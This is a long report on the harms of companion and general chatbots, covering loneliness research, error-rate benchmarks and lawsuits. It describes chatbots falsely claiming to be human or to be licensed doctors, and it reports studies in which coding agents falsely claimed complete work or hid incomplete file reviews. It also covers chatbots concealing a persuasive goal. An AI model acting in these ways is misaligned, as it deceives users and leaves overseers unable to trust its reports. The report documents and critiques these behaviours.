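Conversations about emotional subjects raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points compared with conversations about British politics. Part of that difference may come from the researchers' definition of reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. People probably have more personal problems to discuss than political questions.

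### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference compared with how much people normally vary. Participants in this group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

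Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe, and some participants did describe going back to friends and colleagues with questions. If this is right, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier without manipulating them.

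The result needs to be replicated. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people most attached to their chatbots. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

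### When chatbots help

Companion apps can also reduce loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came largely from feeling heard. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to those without one.

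These findings are compatible with the results of the two-week break. A chat with Dr. Hale could comfort Ruth tonight but leave her lonelier by spring if it takes the place of calls to her sister. Someone with nobody to call might get the same comfort without becoming lonelier. Most of the experiments are too short to distinguish these cases, and serious harm to a few people might not show in the averages if many others benefited a little.

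The evidence of benefit is better for chatbots built as treatment. Woebot delivers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of digital mental health tools, reports that programs of this type have reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in randomized trials. Therabot, a newer program, uses generative AI. In a randomized trial that Moore and colleagues summarize, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using it than people on a waiting list. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that the first systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which pool many studies, also suggest that chatbots based on language models have clinical potential.

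Comparing a program with a waiting list favors the program, because people who receive a treatment often improve partly because they expect to and are given attention, while those on the list know they are getting nothing. Such a trial can show that the program is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "not impressed" by the trials so far and wants new ones to be as rigorous as those for other treatments.

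The company behind Dr. Hale could not rely on these trials to defend its product, because they tested programs that researchers had designed for particular disorders, and nobody has tested Dr. Hale clinically. Ruth's lawyer might even cite both Therabot and Flourish as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

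## In what ways do chatbots deceive their users?

It is easier to show that a chatbot made a false claim than that it caused months of loneliness. For example, one can check whether Dr. Hale has a medical license. Shi and colleagues found that 42% of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed test claims about the outside world, while comparatively few test a model's claims about its own abilities. Yet many of the falsehoods that matter most to users are about the chatbot itself: what it is, what qualifies it to give advice, whether it feels anything, what it has done and whose aims it serves.

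### Claiming to be human

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie," a Meta chatbot character he had met on Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, draws on the chat transcript, which his family shared. The chatbot flirted with him, proposed a meeting, and gave him a New York address and a door code. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

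Evidence that a user believed a chatbot is rarely this clear. Wongbandue was also unusually vulnerable. He had told the chatbot that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. His family spent the day trying to keep him at home, but they didn't find out that Billie was a chatbot until they looked at his phone the next day. His daughter thinks he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. That seems right, though a court would still have to decide whether a fall on the way to the station was a foreseeable result of the lie.

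The chat screen gave conflicting signs of whether Billie was a real person. A line at the top stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, near a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Meta's internal chatbot rules, more than 200 pages long, did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after it, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still claiming to be real.

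Other chatbots vary widely in how readily they admit to being AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models roles such as customer service agent or companion, then asked them direct questions, written by real people, about whether they were AI. Depending on the model, they identified themselves as AI in 8% to 92% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. Evasive answers counted as failures, so GPT-4o's other answers were not all claims to be human. The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model.

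An operator's instructions can make even a normally honest model hide that it is an AI. When the researchers told six of the best performers never to say they were AI, disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90%, with no role or instructions, to under 5%. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three older models that had been told to keep up a human persona. None of their 300 answers to questions such as "Are you a bot?" disclosed that the model was an AI. A company that writes such an instruction can hardly blame the model for the lie, though one that only assigns a role has a somewhat better excuse.

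A rule that chatbots must answer honestly when asked whether they are AI would also leave many users uninformed. The institute showed 784 people an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of their replies were direct questions about this. Some people instead asked "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and many did not probe at all.

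### False medical licenses

Some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed doctors. Spotlight PA, a news organization, tested ten popular companion and role-playing apps for *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026). A reporter picked a doctor character or wrote a description that would produce one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. On five of the apps (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), the character gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. The test copied a state investigation that had led Pennsylvania to sue Character.AI the month before over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist (Michigan Public, 2026).

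The test shows that half of these apps can produce a fake license number. It did not measure how often they do so or how many users believe them, and the reporter knew the doctors were fake. The five cases also differed in how misleading they were. Replika at first declined to give medical advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It supplied a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who did the same would have little reason to be surprised when it agreed. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie, whose license number was 12345, was a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors," and a user who found her there would have had no part in inventing her.

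Assigning a model a profession makes it less likely to mention that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, how they had acquired their expertise and what its limits were. With no persona, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of their answers. With a professional persona, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, and in only 24.0% when the persona was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Some models given the neurosurgeon persona described medical school and surgical residencies. Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AIs, so omitting this was not always a lie.

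Diep then added one sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The company behind Dr. Hale could therefore have kept the character and made it much more truthful by adding a sentence, although about a third of answers would still not have disclosed its true nature.

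### Love, pain and a child

Chatbots sometimes make plainly false claims about their own lives. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot that told a Facebook group it had a gifted and disabled child. Luria also notes that Replika characters regularly declare their love for users. Claims to feel love or pain are harder to judge because philosophers have not settled what it would take for a machine to feel anything. Still, a company has no good grounds for letting its product assert such feelings as fact. In the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm, about a fifth of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied sentience.

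It is often unclear whether users believe these claims. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) reviews research in which even one personal disclosure from a chatbot led users to reveal more about themselves. It also cites a finding that people consider AI-generated empathy convincing until they learn that an AI wrote it. That finding may not apply to companion apps, whose users generally know this from the start and become attached anyway.

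So a claim of feeling can influence someone who doesn't believe it. Ruth might know that nobody is suffering and stay up regardless.

### Work that the chatbot did not do

General assistants increasingly act as agents that carry out tasks by opening files and running commands. A user who has not watched every step depends on the agent's report of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

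In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, the most common problem by far was that the agent had overstated its success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every command it was supposed to run. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures exclude false reports that users missed, which may well have done more harm.

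Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the model either falsely claimed a full review or did not disclose that its review was incomplete.

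| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: did not mention it | Incomplete runs: falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually left the user to assume that the review was complete, which is deception by omission. (Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs.) Agents that made explicit false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A user relying on the report would have had no reason to look for what was missing.

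Both studies compared an agent's reports with its records, so neither had to settle whether a model can intend to deceive. The companies know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behavior. The rates found in the two studies apply to programming and file review, and chatbots may behave differently in other settings. A false report that help was on its way to a suicidal user would be far more dangerous than a false report about a database, but the studies don't show how often that happens.

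### Hidden motives

A chatbot can also deceive users about why it is raising a subject, even when everything else it says is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They instructed the chatbot to argue for one side with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that they were dealing with AI, and the rest saw the same notice together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

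The AI label made almost no difference to support for the policy, which rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. Among people who had read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Hiding the chatbot's purpose thus seems to have accounted for about half of its influence, even though everyone knew it came from a campaign promoting the policy. Some of the lost influence may have been legitimate, since people who distrust a speaker can also dismiss good arguments.

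Chatbots may be able to secretly steer people's financial choices as well as their political ones, since a model with a secret goal also swayed investment choices in the Google DeepMind experiments. Such experiments show that concealed steering can work, but they are not evidence that any company is secretly advertising through its chatbot. An outsider would struggle to find out whether one is, because an instruction to favor a sponsor's sleeping tablets would be in the system prompt, and Ruth would see only a friendly recommendation.

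### Role-play and notices

Companies respond to complaints about chatbots that pose as doctors by saying that the characters are fictional. Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its terms of service describe its products as entertainment. The company said that when a user asks a physician character for a license number, the model invents one to match the role, just as it would invent a patient history. Many role-playing sites also display warnings that everything a character writes is fiction.

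This defense is convincing when the user wrote the character and is playing along, but much less so when the user, like Ruth, sincerely wants to know whether the doctor is real. Companies can't easily tell these users apart, because both may type exactly the same words. But a character can stay in role and still answer a sincere question honestly, as Diep's neurosurgeon often did, so companies can offer role-play without giving up honesty.

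Notices have little effect when they repeat what people already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99% of participants in every group realized they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. Nearly 98% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it correctly, so they had not overlooked it, but it gave them no new reason for caution.

Reminding users of companion apps that they are talking to a chatbot may backfire. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher, argues in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them, so reminders could encourage attachment. She and her co-author also warn that reminders could distress people who are already sad that their companion isn't human, and in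 extreme cases could contribute to suicidal thoughts. MSUToday (2026) makes the more modest point that there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. The researchers base their argument on earlier studies and have not tested reminders on users, so the warning about suicide in particular is speculative.

How a company introduces its chatbot may matter too. A study described by PsyPost found that people disclosed more to a chatbot that researchers presented as human, even when they suspected it was a bot, though the effect was not dramatic. When a small "AI" label appears beside a human name, a photograph and a check mark, those cues may outweigh the label.

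Notices may still help people who really are mistaken. Wongbandue might have stayed at home if the warning had remained on the screen, or if the chatbot's answer had matched it. The persuasion experiment suggests that a notice works better when users learn something new from it. For Ruth, that might be a line beside each of Dr. Hale's answers stating that he has no medical license and that nobody has checked his advice. No one has tested that line on people like her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that users may get used to even a good notice, and that the honesty of a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on the company that writes it.

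## How often are chatbots wrong, and who has been hurt?

A line warning that nobody has checked Dr. Hale's advice would matter most if the advice were often wrong. But even frequent errors may injure few people, because a user has to believe a wrong answer, act on it and come to harm as a result. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about medicines and 1% are wrong. If users believe half of those 10,000 answers, act on a fifth of the ones they believe, and come to harm in one case in 20, the chatbot has injured 50 people. Researchers have measured error rates fairly well, but they know much less about how often users believe wrong answers, act on them and are harmed.

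Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox," in which a more accurate chatbot leads people to trust it more and check it less. For example, if a chatbot were wrong 20% of the time and its users checked nine answers in ten, two errors per hundred answers would get past them. If a better version were wrong only 5% of the time but its users checked one answer in ten, 4.5 errors per hundred would get past them. Li and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens, but it is a good reason not to treat a falling error rate as proof that harm is falling.

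### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Some of the most detailed error figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including health and law. Each question has a short, exact answer that an expert should know. The models work from memory, without searching the web, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

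The firm calculates its hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how many of its answers are false.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All these models could decline to answer, so the high rates suggest that guessing, which most tests reward, is hard to remove.

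A model that gets more questions right can also get more wrong, as OpenAI's o4-mini did on SimpleQA. Suppose that out of 100 questions, model A answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly, while model B answers 50 correctly and five wrongly, and each declines to answer the rest. Model A is the better choice for someone who can spot a wrong answer, but model B may be safer for someone who can't.

The test's net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so two of the figures are enough to work out the rest. The table does this for four real models, using scores published in the October article and on the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column ignores partly correct answers.

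| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also makes more than three times as many errors. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer errors, because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so it must get between about 65 and 79 questions in a hundred right. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would make between 12 and 21 errors per hundred. The last column is probably the most useful to users, since it comes closest to the chance that an answer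 they see is false.

News reports don't always make these distinctions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) says the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time on factual questions. But that rate is a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss puts the model among those that got at least 45% right, so it answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrong. The rate also varies with reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high.

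### Hard questions and easier ones

Models do worse on AA-Omniscience than they would in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models and kept a set hard enough to challenge them. The current version is harder still, because the firm removed questions most models could already answer. Many chatbots can also search the web, which this test does not allow. A person who asks ChatGPT for the capital of Peru is therefore much less likely to get a false answer than these figures might suggest.

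Companies' own tests can produce very different numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, then changed the figure to 2% a few hours later. Fortune (2026) found the change by comparing archived copies of the announcement, which also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate. On the version of AA-Omniscience in use that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can both be correct if the questions and the formula differ, so the rates are of little use to a court or a customer without the questions and formula behind them.

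The newer model does better in both sets of figures, and the improvement is even clearer over a longer period. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% right and about 31% wrong. A year later, on harder questions, Fable 5.2 got 79% right and 12% wrong. Memorized answers do not seem to explain the gains, because models score almost the same on the firm's published questions as on its private ones.

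### News questions

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test that was closer to how people use chatbots. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Another common problem was major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, which appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

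The 20% figure is a better measure of inaccurate output than the 45% figure people often remember, because an answer with a missing link to its source may still be true. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. The journalists also did not grade human-written answers for comparison. The answers date from the spring of 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them. Still, one answer in five is a high rate of serious error for products with access to the web, and it suggests that searching does not remove the problem.

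News errors rarely injure anyone directly. After Pope Francis died, chatbots told some of the broadcasters' testers that he was still in office. A user given that answer would be misinformed but otherwise unharmed. A false answer about where to vote or whether a medicine is under recall could do much more harm, but the study counted errors by type, not by potential harm.

### When people and chatbots work together

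People can make bad decisions even when a chatbot gives them good answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or health websites.

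When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

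In the transcripts, users often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misinterpreted the information they were given. In other conversations, the model listed the right condition among several, but the user did not pick it. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

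Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results predicted the human results poorly. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions or simulated users could therefore honestly report excellent results for a product that does not help its customers.

The trial's main weakness is that its models were already old when the results appeared. A current model might ask for the missing symptoms instead of answering at once. The participants were also healthy people working through fictional cases, with less reason to read carefully than someone in pain. But better medical knowledge could not have closed the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%, because the models already had nearly all the knowledge the task required.

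### The man who replaced his salt

The best-known physical injury linked to a chatbot's factual advice is bromide poisoning in a 60-year-old man, described by Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. After he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave, doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter; normal is below about 7. He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

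Once he was well enough, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The poisoning and its cause are certain, but the chatbot's part in it is much less clear. The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked, what it answered or whether it warned him. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as a doctor presumably would have.

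Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer to a chemistry question and applied it to food. If so, the reply was not a hallucination and would have passed a test that only counts false statements. The fault would be an omission, which few benchmarks test for. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have explicitly told him to eat bromide, or he may have ignored a warning. One test with an old model, months later, cannot show which of these happened, because the same question can get different replies.

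Ruth's case would be easier to prove, because her screenshots would show the question, the dose and the lack of any warning. A doctor who saw her after a fall would still have to think to ask about a chatbot.

### Money, reputations and court filings

Financial losses are probably more common than poisonings, but they are harder to trace. In a case Li and colleagues mention, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. His loss is well documented because he pursued the airline over it. People who follow a chatbot's wrong tax advice may never learn that they missed a deduction, or may get a penalty notice two years later and not remember where the advice came from.

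Much of the evidence about tax and money therefore comes from tests. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? reported asking several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. No saver lost money in the test, and a warning from the bank might well stop a real saver from depositing too much.

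False statements can also damage a person's reputation, whether or not that person is the user. Li and colleagues describe a chatbot's list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment, which included an American law professor and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. Someone other than the professor had asked for the list. In another of their cases, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and it falsely replied that he had murdered his children. As far as the account goes, only he read that reply. Whether such statements can lead to a successful lawsuit depends on rules about publication and fault.

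The largest collection of documented errors comes from the courts. According to Voss, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000. The exact total deserves some caution because Voss's article reports the count secondhand and is imprecise about hallucination rates.

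Invented court citations are unusually easy to confirm because a decision either exists or doesn't, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up. The harm is also concrete, because someone has to spend paid hours searching for cases that don't exist, and a client may lose a legal argument or be left without a lawyer.

More lawyers and more people representing themselves were using chatbots, and judges had learned to check, so the eightfold rise does not mean that chatbots became eight times less reliable. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 1,598. Laboratory tests don't provide one either. Shi and colleagues report that studies have found models inventing from 6% to more than 90% of their citations, a range so wide that it mostly reflects differences in the models and the questions.

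### Why incident databases cannot give a rate

Several organizations keep public lists of harm involving AI. One of these, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Such lists show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how often it does. A plaintiff could cite one to argue that a company should have foreseen the harm.

Incident databases can't be used to calculate a rate of injury because they contain neither a complete count nor a representative sample. Journalists write about the man who ate bromide because his story is strange, but not about a person who took twice the right dose of an antacid and felt sick for an afternoon. A family may not know that a relative had been asking a chatbot for advice. The databases therefore miss some harms, and they may also list others more than once under different headlines or include allegations that no court has examined.

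A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of users or medical questions. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between February and December 2026. If reported incidents had also grown by a third, the risk to each user might have stayed the same or even fallen, since newspapers were by then paying far more attention to chatbots. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has a chapter on responsible AI that covers incidents and tests of factual accuracy, but according to its introduction, persistent gaps in measurement limit the discussion.

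Better data would have to start from the conversations. Researchers could draw a random sample of medical chats, have doctors grade the advice, and ask the users a month later what they did and how they were. The companies hold the chats, so they would have to take part. Users would also have to agree to the follow-up, and those who were seriously harmed might be the hardest to reach.

### Errors compared with what?

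Even a perfect count of injuries would leave out the people chatbots help. A fair assessment has to compare the chatbot with what the user would otherwise have done. Search engines return pages with false information, friends give bad advice, and someone who asks nobody may ignore a symptom that needs treatment.

The Oxford trial made that comparison for medical decisions and found that chatbots did no better than ordinary methods. It did not include a group that received no help, so it doesn't show whether using a chatbot is better than guessing.

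In experiments on choosing a car, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft found that people who searched with a language model finished faster and with fewer queries than those who used a conventional search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate on routine questions, but considerably worse on a question the model got wrong, because many accepted its answer. When the researchers highlighted the less certain parts of the model's answer in color, people caught more of the errors. Saving ten minutes is useful, but it doesn't justify getting a medicine's dose wrong, so whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends heavily on the subject.

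It also depends on what else is available. Ruth had a leaflet in the box that gave the correct dose, so Dr. Hale's answer could only make her worse informed. A person with a frightening symptom who has no doctor and can't afford one has more to gain from an answer that is usually right, but may also be less able to recognize a wrong one.

Trained users seem to benefit more from the technology. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health reported that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool alerted clinicians to possible mistakes in their decisions, and they could overrule it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, and the study did not show that patients recovered any better.

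## Can an injured user sue over emotional manipulation?

Ruth could sue over a broken hip more easily than over the plea that kept her up at night, because American law has no tort called emotional manipulation. A lawyer has to fit such conduct into an older kind of claim, and most families who have sued chatbot companies over a death have chosen product liability. By Moen's count, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026, and the largest group of cases was still pending on 1 December.

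### What Megan Garcia alleged

The most detailed ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order that Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed on 20 May 2025. The facts in it are Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. Garcia says he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He quit the basketball team, spent more time alone in his room, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore the romantic interest of other women. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

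In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king." He took his own life moments afterward. (The order misprints the year of his death as 2025.)

Garcia blamed the app's design as well as what its characters said. The characters stuttered, said "Uhm," showed typing dots and often insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

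### Is an app a product?

Product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida law has no fixed definition of a product, and the legal treatise that its courts follow gives examples such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. For instance, a mother who believed that a video game had inspired someone to stab her son could not use product liability against the game's maker. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver.

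Judge Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia could therefore claim that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms.

This distinction is hard to apply to emotional manipulation, which consists mostly of words. Dr. Hale's plea is an expression. If the company chose to reward long sessions in training, that was a design choice, and so was its failure to check what characters say when a user tries to leave. Ruth's lawyer would sue over those choices and present the plea as their result. The company would reply that Ruth's complaint is really about the words.

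Judge Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." That reasoning may be too broad, since every sentence in an app is possible only because of how someone designed it. The law professor Eric Goldman is skeptical of this kind of lawsuit and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

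### The other claims in Garcia

The defendants had an objection to each of Garcia's claims, and all but one of the claims in the table survived.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Judge Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app is a service | Survived, but only for design defects |
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with the boy and so no duty | Survived, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
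| Failure to warn | Nothing suggests his mother would have read a warning | Survived, because she alleged that she would have kept him off the app |
| Deceptive trade practices | The alleged deception did not harm him | Survived, because she alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | He received premium features for his money | Survived, because the company also collected his personal data |
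| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at his mother | Dismissed |

On negligence, Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over the app gave it a duty to protect him. Judge Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this, and pointed to a case in which a hospital's duty rested on its ability to supervise and restrain a confined patient. The judge relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take care to reduce it. Garcia had alleged that Google employees warned years earlier that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Google had also refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's two founders, citing its safety policies.

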